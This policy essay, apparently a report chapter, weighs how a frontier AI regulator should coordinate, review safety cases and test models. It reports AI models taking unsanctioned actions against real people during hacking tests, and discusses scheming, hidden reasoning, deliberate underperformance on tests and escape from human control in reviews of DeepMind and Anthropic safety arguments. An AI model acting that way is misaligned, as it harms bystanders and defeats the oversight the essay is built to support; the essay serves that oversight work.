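Britain has no such office. Its competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which started in 2020, according to another Mondaq (2026) article. Membership is voluntary. Each regulator interprets five government principles, such as safety and fairness, for its own field, so two of them could reasonably disagree about whether the same model is safe. After the leak at the bank, the forum would bring together the financial and data regulators but not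 the AI Security Institute, which might know the most about the model.

### One central body or a network

Britain's parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights has proposed a single independent body, set up by statute, that would hear concerns about AI, oversee AI companies, monitor harms, set codes of practice and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee objects that current law deals with particular harms and sectors, and that regulators can neither test a model before release nor stop it. The campaign group Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the committee published its report on 14 September 2026, and that the government missed its deadline to reply and has made no commitments.

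In February, the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned officials from the communications, data protection and equality regulators (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, transcript, 2026). Computer Weekly reported that the regulators themselves preferred a coordinating body to a single super-regulator and stressed that AI is a general-purpose technology. They have an obvious interest in keeping their territory, but they also have a point, because a body responsible for all AI would have to understand mortgages, hospital scans and school exams.

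Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, saying that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator, even though medicines can also raise privacy and human rights issues. The comparison seems to support a narrower body than the one the committee proposed. A medicines regulator judges the product and leaves most of what doctors do with it to others. The committee's body would oversee the entire supply chain, and would presumably also police the uses of profiling and biometric data that the committee wants to ban. It could expect regular complaints about problems like biased recruitment software. These deserve answers, but because they are easy to count, Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that they would crowd out the slow work of checking frontier evaluations unless a separate unit did the checking.

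Ritchie (2026), in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues for a narrower regulator. (Andy Burnham is Britain's prime minister.) It would cover only the most powerful models and work alongside the sector regulators, much as rules requiring seatbelts in cars work alongside rules on driving. Ritchie argues that this would be more efficient, because the government could ask a handful of developers once to make their models resist attempts to get round safeguards, rather than asking thousands of businesses that cannot change the model. Ritchie also argues that only developers can reduce some harms, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon or escaping human control.

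The British government's position is that regulators "who understand their sectors" should regulate AI where people use it, according to a statement by Baroness Lloyd of Effra that Ritchie quotes. European finance provides some good evidence for this. On 25 June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board warned that frontier models could discover weaknesses in banks' software and carry out full-scale attacks by themselves. According to Maples Group's *Ireland Update* (2026), the European Central Bank wrote within two weeks to the chief executives of all the large banks it supervises, telling them to submit action plans by the end of October. It also postponed an annual questionnaire by five months so that the banks could concentrate on the threat, which a new AI regulator would be unlikely to have known to do.

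But the central bank could only tell banks to defend themselves better, and its letter did nothing to reduce the models' ability to hack. The episode strongly supports keeping financial supervisors involved, but it gives little reason to do without a frontier regulator.

As a compromise, one central body could coordinate the network of regulators. In *An Ethical AI Future*, the British think tank Policy Connect recommends an independent statutory body with strong regulatory authority that would also convene the sector regulators and could lead the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum.

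Closer ties could also lead developers to stop confiding in the AI Security Institute, for fear that a regulator would use what they say against them. For this reason, Ritchie would keep the two bodies separate and strictly limit the information that passes between them. But the regulator might then approve a safety case without knowing that the institute had easily defeated the model's safeguards. The limits would need an exception for serious danger, like the 72-hour reports in Anthropic's draft bill. The regulator could also demand the institute's findings from the developer. This would keep the institute's promise of confidentiality, but it would give developers another reason to avoid being tested.

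### Dividing the work between countries

The EU's AI Act covers companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But Michael McGrath, the EU's justice commissioner, said in October 2026 that the EU can't enforce its law outside its territory and that the world needs more coordination, according to LBC's *EU 'satisfied for now' on AI regulation, says justice commissioner*.

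*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reviews the tasks that the EU AI Office and Britain's institute share and suggests how closely the two should work together on each. Its suggestions fit the four kinds of coordination fairly well, but add a fifth option of working separately.

| Arrangement | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share information | Both gain from the same evidence, and little of it is sensitive | Telling each other about incidents reported at home |
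| Divide work | One body has a special strength | Britain develops new tests, and the EU fits tests into its regulatory process |
| Agree methods | Each needs to be able to use the other's results | A common definition of an incident |
| Act jointly | The matter is urgent, or too big for either body alone | Testing models together after release |
| Stay apart | Secrets are involved, joint work costs too much, or priorities differ | Tests that draw on national security information |

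When Thurnherr and colleagues wrote, the British institute had evaluated 16 models and the EU AI Office none, so the EU had much to gain from accepting British results. Developers might not welcome this, because they give the British institute access voluntarily and the EU AI Office is a regulator. The fear that Ritchie describes within Britain therefore also applies between Britain and the EU.

Relying on a partner is also risky because the partner can lose access to models, as Britain's institute did with some new ones in 2026. If the EU had left the testing of those models to Britain, it would have had no results either. A regulator that divides work with a foreign body needs to keep enough staff to take over the partner's share.

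Burnham wants a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims for it: people should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in; developers should disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the wrong hands. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

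The aims leave the hard questions open, including whether a developer could refuse to admit the independent experts. Countries will probably find it easier to agree on how to report an incident or document a test than on how much risk is acceptable. Companies may well support this, since technology firms told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that they would welcome more harmonised rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. One set of rules is cheaper to follow than several, and lax rules are cheaper still. That is why Paskov and colleagues didn't want their taskforce to put alignment ahead of quality.

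*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). National regulators would still oversee developers, while the agency would harmonise and monitor the national regulatory systems. It could grow out of the network of AI safety institutes, starting with evaluations and moving on to agreed safeguards, compliance checks and trial inspections of data centres. A separate treaty would give countries a reason to join by barring any country whose system the agency had not certified from importing the most advanced AI chips.

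The plan assumes that frontier training will continue to need enormous numbers of these chips, which few companies can make or afford. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if developers learned to train such models with far less computing power or to spread the training over many sites. The agency would have to promote research and access to AI as well as monitor safety, and it might be lenient with a country whose participation it needed. Belfield expects institutions like this to take years or decades to build, so a national regulator can't plan on having one.

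### Whether coordination is core

Coordination is a core function of Ireland's AI Office because the Office exists mostly to coordinate. A frontier AI regulator has a different purpose, and whether coordination is one of its core functions depends on the kind of coordination.

If the regulator finds that a model can break into hospital computers and orders the developer to fix the problem but tells nobody else, the hospitals remain exposed during the weeks that the repair takes, even though review and enforcement have both worked. Warning others therefore passes the purpose test. Nobody else could take over the job, because the regulator may be the only public body that knows about the danger and has the legal authority to disclose it. The same applies to receiving warnings about models, since the regulator has to reopen the safety case when one arrives.

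Most other coordination supports the regulator's work but is not a core function. Shared formats make evaluations easier to review, but another body can negotiate them, as Britain's institute is preparing to do. An office like Ireland's can chair the forum and keep the register. Dividing work is partly core. Someone else can draw up the plan, but as part of quality control the regulator has to judge for itself whether another body's findings are good enough to rely on.

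The conflict test also supports keeping the duty to coordinate narrow. A minister can easily count meetings and signed agreements, so a regulator with a broad duty could appear productive while its reviews got worse. Receiving warnings improves reviews, because reviewers can use each one to decide where to look. A statute could require the regulator to staff a contact point day and night and to pass on serious dangers. It could also name the domestic and foreign bodies with which the regulator may share confidential findings.

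## How the review of a safety case divides among the functions

Reviewing a safety case involves roughly nine jobs that need different skills, and only some of them need legal authority. One of these jobs is to find which step in the developer's safety case turned out to be false after a serious warning about a model reaches the regulator. A legislature that gives all of these jobs to private reviewers may give away a decision that belongs to the public, but if it keeps them all in the regulator, officials will spend time on work that others could do equally well.

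### The steps and who could take them

The table assigns each step to guidance, quality control, coordination or decision. A decision here means using legal authority to settle what the developer may do.

| Step | What the reviewer does | Function | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Finds out which version of the model the case covers, who will use it, and what decision depends on the case | Guidance | The regulator says what every case must state; any trained reviewer can check that it is there |
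| Definitions | Checks that terms such as "severe harm" are exact enough to test | Guidance | The regulator for levels of harm, the developer for technical terms |
| Risk pathways | Lists the ways the model could cause harm and compares the list with the developer's | Coordination | An AI safety institute, security and health agencies, and sector regulators |
| Inferences | Asks whether the sub-claims, if true, would establish the claim above them | Quality control | An institute or a verifier |
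| Evidence | Asks how strongly each result supports its sub-claim, and repeats some tests | Quality control | An institute or a verifier with access to the model |
| Defeaters | Collects specific reasons for doubt and records which of them the developer has answered | Quality control | Anyone competent, including outside researchers if the case is public |
| Remaining risk | Judges how much danger the unanswered doubts leave, and whether that is tolerable | Decision | The regulator, with technical advice |
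| Verdict | Accepts the case, rejects it or asks for more | Decision | The regulator |
| Reopening | States which changes or events would end the case's validity | Decision | The regulator; other bodies supply the warnings |

Some of these assignments are debatable. Risk pathways appear under coordination because no single body knows enough to list them. For example, a bank supervisor knows which payment systems have no backup, and a security agency may know of a threat that it can't describe to the developer. Somebody has to collect what each body can contribute, but it doesn't have to be the regulator.

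Judging the remaining risk is partly technical. An institute can estimate the chance that a safeguard fails, but it has no authority to decide that the public should accept that chance. The regulator applies a level of acceptable risk that the law or the government has set, and it can't pass this job to a verifier just because the verifier is better at calculating the risk.

The three steps under quality control take up most of the time and are the easiest to hand over to outside reviewers, as long as the regulator's own staff can repeat enough of the work to notice a bad review. But in the most detailed public example of an outside review, the reviewers found much of what was wrong during the earliest steps, which took the least effort.

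### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case meant to show that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer doesn't share. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed the case from outside the company (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months.

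DeepMind's argument had two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation, such as how the company runs and monitors it.
- Tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

The team used Assurance 2.0, a method that team member Robin Bloomfield had developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. It breaks a safety case into claims, the evidence for them, and the arguments that connect the two. Each argument needs a justification for why its sub-claims are enough to establish the claim above them. Reviewers record their doubts as defeaters, which they attach to the parts of the case they question. The method sets a very demanding standard, because a case is complete only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion.

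#### Scope and definitions

Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether the case had informed a decision to deploy the model or was only research. Its top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but the text argued only about harm through scheming. The case applied to "internal deployment", which might have meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

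The case also didn't define severe harm. In another paper, DeepMind had written that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers had to define it themselves, and chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind has a point that a company shouldn't decide alone how many deaths count as severe, and that is a reason for a public body to set the number before anyone writes the case. Otherwise every reviewer will invent a different one.

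#### Risk pathways and inferences

The team made its own list of ways the model could do damage, some of which needed neither stealth nor awareness. For example, an engineer might give a coding agent too much access, and a colleague might approve its faulty change, which could then bring down services that hospitals and airlines depend on. This example is a good objection to DeepMind's broad top claim but a much weaker one to the narrower argument about scheming, because it involves no scheming.

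DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers answered with two accidents in which nobody at the company had been stealthy. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software and lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended orders. CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold.

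#### Evidence

Two members of the team used confirmation theory to weigh the test results, checking whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. Suppose that a model without a dangerous skill fails a set of tests 95% of the time, and that a reviewer initially thinks the model is equally likely to have the skill or lack it.

| How often a model with the skill would also fail | Reviewer's belief, after a failure, that the model lacks the skill |
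|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 60%, because the tests cover only part of the skill | 61% |

These numbers are invented. Barrett and colleagues gave none, because any estimates would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They used five grades instead, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

The two reviewers found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the two abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak confirmation that it lacked them in real use. The second grade was weaker partly because nine of the eleven tests of awareness were variations on one idea, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers found that grading the evidence forced them to think carefully, but that the grades were not directly useful. A regulator short of time could probably skip the grades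 and still ask how strongly the tests support the claim that a model lacks an ability.

#### Defeaters and counter-cases

The team listed 20 defeaters, or doubts that could undermine the safety case, half of which DeepMind had already noted. DeepMind still expected its case to hold in the near future, but it didn't estimate how much risk the open doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable. A quality reviewer can report that a doubt is open, but someone with authority must decide whether the risk to the public is acceptable.

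The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion:

- Evaluations: tests of behaviour on particular tasks can't, on their own, give enough assurance that a dangerous ability is absent.
- Human oversight: DeepMind relied on staff to catch bad behaviour, but didn't describe who would check what or how quickly they could step in. A model can also produce far more work than people can read.
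- The company: good test results are not enough without evidence that the developer controls changes to the model, protects its testing equipment, employs competent safety staff and gives someone the power to say no.

None of the counter-cases is meant to prove that the model will cause harm. The one about the company matters most for a regulator's remit, because a reviewer can't settle it by reading more test results, and someone would have to inspect the company in person.

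#### Reopening the case

DeepMind meant its safety case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers objected that this limit wasn't tied to anything measurable. Developers improve planning and awareness because these make a model more useful, so ordinary product work steadily weakens any argument that the model lacks these abilities. The reviewers wanted conditions that would trigger a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in test results or wider use.

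#### What more contact would have changed

DeepMind clarified the top claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team worked from published documents, so it spent much of its time reconstructing what was missing, including a model of the whole system in which the language model was one of eleven components.

Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case and asked for the missing material. The members could already see that the case was incomplete when they first read it individually. A regulator could save months by checking scope and definitions first and sending an incomplete case back before anybody weighs the evidence.

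The review was hard on DeepMind in applying the standard for a deployment decision to what may have been a research paper. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for publishing the case and setting out its argument unusually clearly, and they worried that criticism might discourage other developers from doing the same. That worry is reasonable while publication is voluntary, but a legal duty to submit safety cases would largely remove it.

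### What METR could do with more access

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which serve much the same purpose as safety cases. It could ask questions and get answers, which changed its findings.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Anthropic's argument that two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage. METR read the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, and gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training hadn't penalised the models for writing down bad intentions, a penalty that can teach them to hide their reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, which no reviewer could have found from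 public documents. Anthropic then revised parts of the report.

METR also wanted to check whether the company's answers were true by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published. The number of significant issues in its review fell from six to three over successive drafts.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and took about three weeks. METR asked for more information on over two dozen points and rated each major claim on whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. These ratings could differ for the same claim. For example, Anthropic claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned aims from Anthropic's tests. METR found the information sufficient but the reasoning significantly flawed,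 and was uncertain whether the claim was true.

Some of the evidence was thin. Anthropic relied mainly on an employee survey to show that the model's abilities were limited. In the final count, none of the 16 employees thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had first said that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. A reviewer who saw only the final count would not have known about those changes, and METR couldn't tell how much pressure the five had felt.

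METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A regulator that must decide before release will not have that reassurance. It is also fairly weak reassurance about rare disasters, since a model with a 1% chance of causing one each month would have a 98% chance of going two months without one.

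#### Judging the argument and judging the risk

In May 2026 METR published a review that assessed the quality of an argument separately from the truth of its conclusion. Anthropic had argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported such automation since the model's release.

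A regulator needs to judge the safety case and the model separately. If the argument is bad but the model is probably safe, the developer should rewrite the case, and an emergency order may be unnecessary. If the argument looks good but the regulator has other reasons to fear the model, it should be able to act on them. A statute that lets the regulator judge only the safety case would prevent this.

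The distinction could also be abused. If a developer's weak case gets through because the regulator has reassuring evidence of its own, the developer will have little reason to write a better one next time. The regulator could instead reject the case but accept the risk for a limited period.

#### Access on the developer's terms

METR carried out its early reviews under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the Opus 4.6 review but didn't, and METR reports that the only change was to reword one minor issue. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access broadly similar to that of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Under the new terms, METR may publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions.

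In November METR reported that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated how fast the company's AI development was accelerating. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes how Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which may well be true. A regulator could read the same material and act on it without publishing it, whereas a verifier with no legal powers has to rely mostly on publicity.

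When review is voluntary, the company also decides when it happens. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's own governance, could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not. METR had access that autumn at Anthropic's invitation.

### The objection from bias and paperwork

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in certification and regulation that they encourage confirmation bias. In her view, people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will read ambiguous evidence in its favour. A reviewer who starts from the finished argument may well do the same. Leveson thinks safety engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe.

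The best-known bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that leaking fuel had most likely reached a very hot pipe. This danger had been present in the aircraft's layout for decades.

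The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod only a few years before the accident. It left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The responsible team at the Ministry of Defence still signed it off, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having properly read the reports. Haddon-Cave found that nearly everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that writing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

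On paper, the Nimrod safety case had an author, an independent reviewer and a decision-maker, so appointing separate people for each step gives no protection if none of them does the work. The step that failed also needed little expertise, since an official who knew nothing about fuel pipes could have asked why so many hazards were unresolved. A regulator that lets a verifier check the inferences should at least ask for the list of open defeaters and refuse to proceed without an explanation for each.

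Defenders of safety cases can point out that Haddon-Cave didn't recommend abolishing them. He wanted shorter ones, which the people responsible for the aircraft would write themselves, and he suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage complacency. Buhl and colleagues draw a similar lesson from other industries. In their view a capable review body is essential, because errors and confirmation bias may otherwise badly distort safety cases. They suggest that a regulator could also receive a document from a third party that makes the opposite argument, that the system is dangerous. (They call this a "risk case" too, which is confusing, because Haddon-Cave used the term for the operator's own document.)

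Barrett and colleagues took Leveson's advice and wrote counter-cases to DeepMind's case, aiming to show that the model wasn't safe to deploy. OpenAI's internal dissent reports serve a similar purpose.

The reply is fairly convincing about bias, because an author's bias does less harm if somebody else has the job of attacking the argument, and a regulator can require that. It is less convincing about paperwork, because a hostile review can become routine too. A verifier may copy most of a new counter-case from its last one. It would help to use separate examiners who don't see each other's work. It would also help to include an occasional safety case with a deliberate flaw, so the regulator could test whether its reviewers are reading carefully.

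Leveson's objection also applies to the regulator. An official who has accepted a case has a reason to keep believing it, and may dismiss a warning that suggests accepting it was a mistake. The regulator would be wise to have different staff decide whether to reopen a case.

### Accepting a case or only commenting on it

Under some British legal regimes, the regulator must agree to a safety case before work can go ahead, but under at least one it examines the case without formally accepting it.

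The offshore rules followed the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, which killed 167 people. An operator may not run a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Acceptance means the regulator is satisfied with the operator's approach to major hazards, but the operator remains responsible for safety. The regulator must also accept any material change to the case, and the operator must review the whole case at least every five years.

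The Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches conditions to each nuclear site licence. These let it set hold points, where the operator must stop and get permission, for example before it restarts a reactor after a planned shutdown. Inspectors check a sample of the safety case rather than every page, and look hardest at the parts where an error would be most dangerous. Buhl and colleagues note that nuclear regulators commonly give feedback on early drafts as well, despite the conflict between advising on a safety case and judging it.

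Onshore chemical plants come under a looser arrangement, although Buhl and colleagues group them with the industries whose regulators must approve a safety case first. Under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, the operator of a high-hazard site submits a safety report. The regulator examines the report and tells the operator its conclusions, but doesn't formally accept it. The regulator must still prohibit a plant from operating if the precautions against a major accident are seriously deficient.

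For frontier AI, the main difference between requiring a regulator's acceptance and only receiving its comments is whether the developer or the public bears the consequences of a slow review. If the developer needs acceptance, a slow review delays its product, which gives it equally strong reasons to supply missing material and to lobby for quicker reviews. If the regulator only comments, the developer can go ahead while officials are still reading, and the public bears the risk. METR's reviews show that comments can improve a safety argument without legal force, since Anthropic made changes after each round. But METR still had three significant issues with the 2025 report when it was finished, and nothing obliged Anthropic to resolve them.

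Acceptance can also mislead the public, who will tend to read "accepted" as "safe" whatever the statute says. After an accident, the developer will point to the regulator's signature, and the regulator may then become very cautious or defend a bad decision. If the regulator only comments on the safety case, responsibility stays more clearly with the developer.

Speed is less of an obstacle than it seems. Suppose that six developers each submit four safety cases a year, and that each case takes as much work as the DeepMind review. One round of review for every case would take 96 person-months a year, or eight people working full-time. A full-time team of six could finish one case in about three weeks, roughly as long as METR's review of Opus 4.6 took. The actual workload would be higher, because the DeepMind team did not repeat any tests and completed only one round. Barrett and colleagues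 leave open whether a quicker cycle is possible and how many rounds a good review needs. Even so, the regulator could review the major decisions.

The regulator couldn't give every small update a full review. Hold points in nuclear regulation, where work stops until the regulator agrees that it can continue, suggest a compromise. The developer would need the regulator's acceptance before a few important steps, such as giving a new model to staff or releasing it to the public, and before any change that breaks a condition of the existing safety case. Between these points, the regulator would read updates and comment on them. The compromise depends heavily on those conditions, because a developer that can decide for itself which changes are minor will rarely classify one as major.

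### Building a body that can review

Buhl and colleagues name three institutional challenges for safety cases, and each affects the steps differently.

A regulator must appoint someone to receive safety cases and keep them secure, because they will contain trade secrets and possibly information that would help an attacker. Developers need a way to appeal, and someone should audit the reviewers from time to time. Most of these safeguards matter for the verdict, where a mistake can cost a developer a lot of money or expose the public to danger. A verifier that only tests inferences also needs secure storage, but a developer can dispute its findings before the regulator decides.

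Review bodies also need capacity and expertise, which are often hard to combine with independence. Inside a company, an ethics board may be more independent than the safety team but have less time and less experience with the models. A public regulator faces a similar choice when it hires. Buhl and colleagues suggest that governments consider setting up provisional bodies that at first mainly give advice or feedback on safety cases and later gain the power to decide. They warn decision-makers not to rely too heavily on safety cases before then.

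Third parties can fill some of the gaps, and Buhl and colleagues describe several ways to involve them. An outside organisation might supply a piece of evidence, review the entire case, or answer one question for the reviewer, such as whether an evaluation is reproducible. An organisation that supplied evidence for a case shouldn't also review it. Because there are so few competent evaluators, sometimes every outside organisation qualified to check a result will have helped produce it, and the regulator will have to do the check itself.

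A gradual start makes sense because nobody has yet reviewed enough frontier safety cases to know what a good one looks like, but it carries the risk that an advisory body stays advisory. Developers will get used to comments they can ignore and will argue against any change. A statute could set the date from which developers must have their safety cases accepted, so that only a new vote could postpone it. Until then, the regulator would need at least the chemical regulator's power to prohibit an operation when the precautions are seriously deficient.

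## Whether a regulator should also test models, do research or promote the industry

A review body that begins by commenting on safety cases would learn a lot by testing models itself. People disagree about whether it should keep testing once it has the power to reject a case, and about whether a regulator should do research or promote the industry it regulates. The purpose, handover and conflict tests don't produce the same result for all of these functions.

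### When a public body should run the test

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, eight American and one European, to find out why public bodies do most of the checking in some industries and private firms do it in others. It divides an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body assesses only the auditors.

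Four conditions make an audit "critical" in their sense:

- Risk to others: a failure could badly hurt people who had no say in the matter.
- Uncertainty: experts can't predict the risk well or don't agree how to measure it.
- Sensitive information: the auditor has to see things that would be dangerous or costly if they leaked.
- Cost of verification: checking the company's claims takes a lot of skilled work and close access.

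Stein and colleagues want a public body, or specialists it appoints, to carry out critical audits. For other audits, they give more weight to efficiency and consider who already has the staff, skills and access. The number of audits also matters, because a public body can examine a handful of aircraft makers but not every model of radio.

Tests of AI models range from routine benchmarks, such as automated multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to history, to biological weapons tests in which novices attempt difficult laboratory steps with help from a model that has no safeguards.

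| Condition | Biological weapons test | Routine benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to others | A false reassurance could contribute to mass deaths | A wrong score mostly means that somebody buys a weaker model |
| Uncertainty | High, because experts have no agreed method | Low, because each question has a known answer |
| Sensitive information | The tasks reveal which steps stop most people from making a weapon | Often none, since many question sets are public |
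| Cost of verification | Weeks or months of work by specialists, with special access to the model | An automated run through the interface that customers use |
| Who should run it | A public body or specialists it appoints | A private evaluator under public oversight |

The British government gave a similar reason for public testing when it set up its own institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) says that only governments can run tests related to national security, because these require access to very sensitive knowledge. This slightly overstates the case, since a government can give outside biologists a security clearance and hire them for one test, which is what Stein and colleagues mean by appointed specialists. The government still has to control what the biologists see and who reads their results.

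A multiple-choice quiz on handling a dangerous virus is harder to assign to either a public body or private evaluators. Like a routine benchmark, it costs almost nothing to run and needs no special access. But the questions could help an attacker, and a developer that saw them could train its model to answer them wrongly. Stein and colleagues mostly sort tests by technique and leave benchmarks to private evaluators. For a quiz like this, the subject matters more than the technique, and a public body should probably hold the questions.

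The evidence behind the four conditions is suggestive but not strong. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 to 3 on up to seven factors, including the four conditions, and averaged the scores. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants scored highest, at 2.66, followed by aviation at 2.43, while accounting and radio devices scored lowest, at 1.43. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing in the high-scoring industries. Advanced AI could score from 1.7 to 2.86, which covers most of the range, depending on what one assumes about its dangers and its market. Whether the comparison favours testing by the state therefore depends on whether one already thinks AI is more like nuclear power or accounting.

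Stein and colleagues also acknowledge that they describe who does the audits and don't assess how well auditors do their job. Aviation is one of their examples of heavy public involvement, but the American regulator lost track of the software on the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Whether that public body should be the regulator

Stein and colleagues use "public body" to mean whichever government institution is mainly responsible for audits, which could be an AI safety institute. Their criteria help a government choose between public and private testers, but not between a regulator and an institute.

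Testing serves a regulator's purpose, since a regulator that relied on developers' own results for biological weapons would have to take those results on trust. It is less clear that the testing must stay with the regulator. An institute is independent of the developers, a statute can give it a right of access, and it can hold secrets as safely as a regulator can, so the regulator doesn't have to run most tests itself.

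A regulator that tests models may also face a conflict of interest, because testing can itself cause harm. In August 2026 the British institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The institute changed its procedures afterwards. If it had also been the regulator, it would have had to investigate its own accident and decide whether to punish a developer for a similar one.

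But a regulator that never tests anything will slowly lose the ability to judge other people's tests. Someone who has spent a month trying to draw out a model's hidden ability can recognize a half-hearted attempt in a written report. Stein and colleagues advise institutes to build their competence by doing audits, and the same advice applies to a regulator's reviewers. They report that in several industries, such as aviation and medical products, public bodies learned enough from continued access to write clearer guidelines, which later let private auditors take over some of the work.

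The regulator should therefore repeat a sample of tests, especially where a mistake would be most dangerous, and leave the rest to an institute or to verifiers. Accidents could still happen during the regulator's own tests, so it would be sensible to name an outside investigator in advance.

### Research and the first safety institutes

Most of the public bodies that test frontier models also do research, and several were patterned on Britain's. The British body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. It has been called the AI Security Institute since 2025.

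Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, group it with the American and Japanese institutes of the same period. All three were technical government bodies that concentrated on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues found three core functions:

- Research: the institutes develop the science of testing, study AI safety more broadly and help the field to grow.
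- Standards: they write guidelines and procedures meant to change what companies and governments do.
- Cooperation: they connect governments, companies and researchers, at home and abroad.

Araujo and colleagues leave testing off this list because they treat it as the central activity that the other functions serve. The British government divided the work differently. The department's 2023 paper gives its institute the core functions of developing and running evaluations, driving foundational safety research, and helping governments, companies and researchers exchange information. The paper mentions standards only as something the institute would support. It also says the institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release a model.

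A regulator cannot simply adopt either list, because it needs to learn only enough to make its decisions, while an institute may exist to learn. Whether a regulator should do research depends on the kind of research.

Research on better tests is the closest to the regulator's core functions. Without a way to detect a model that deliberately underperforms on tests, reviewers can't rely on any argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous. But an institute or a university can do this research, as long as the regulator's staff understand the results and can say which questions they need answered.

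Research on making models safer looks less suitable for a regulator. The British institute's early plans included new safety methods that companies and universities had neglected, which is a good use of public money. But if a regulator's scientists invented a safeguard and a developer relied on it in a safety case, the regulator would have the same conflict of interest as an official who advises on a draft and then judges it. The conflict could last longer, because a scientist's reputation may depend on the method for years. Grants and training programmes for outside researchers raise fewer problems, but they have little to do with judging any particular model.

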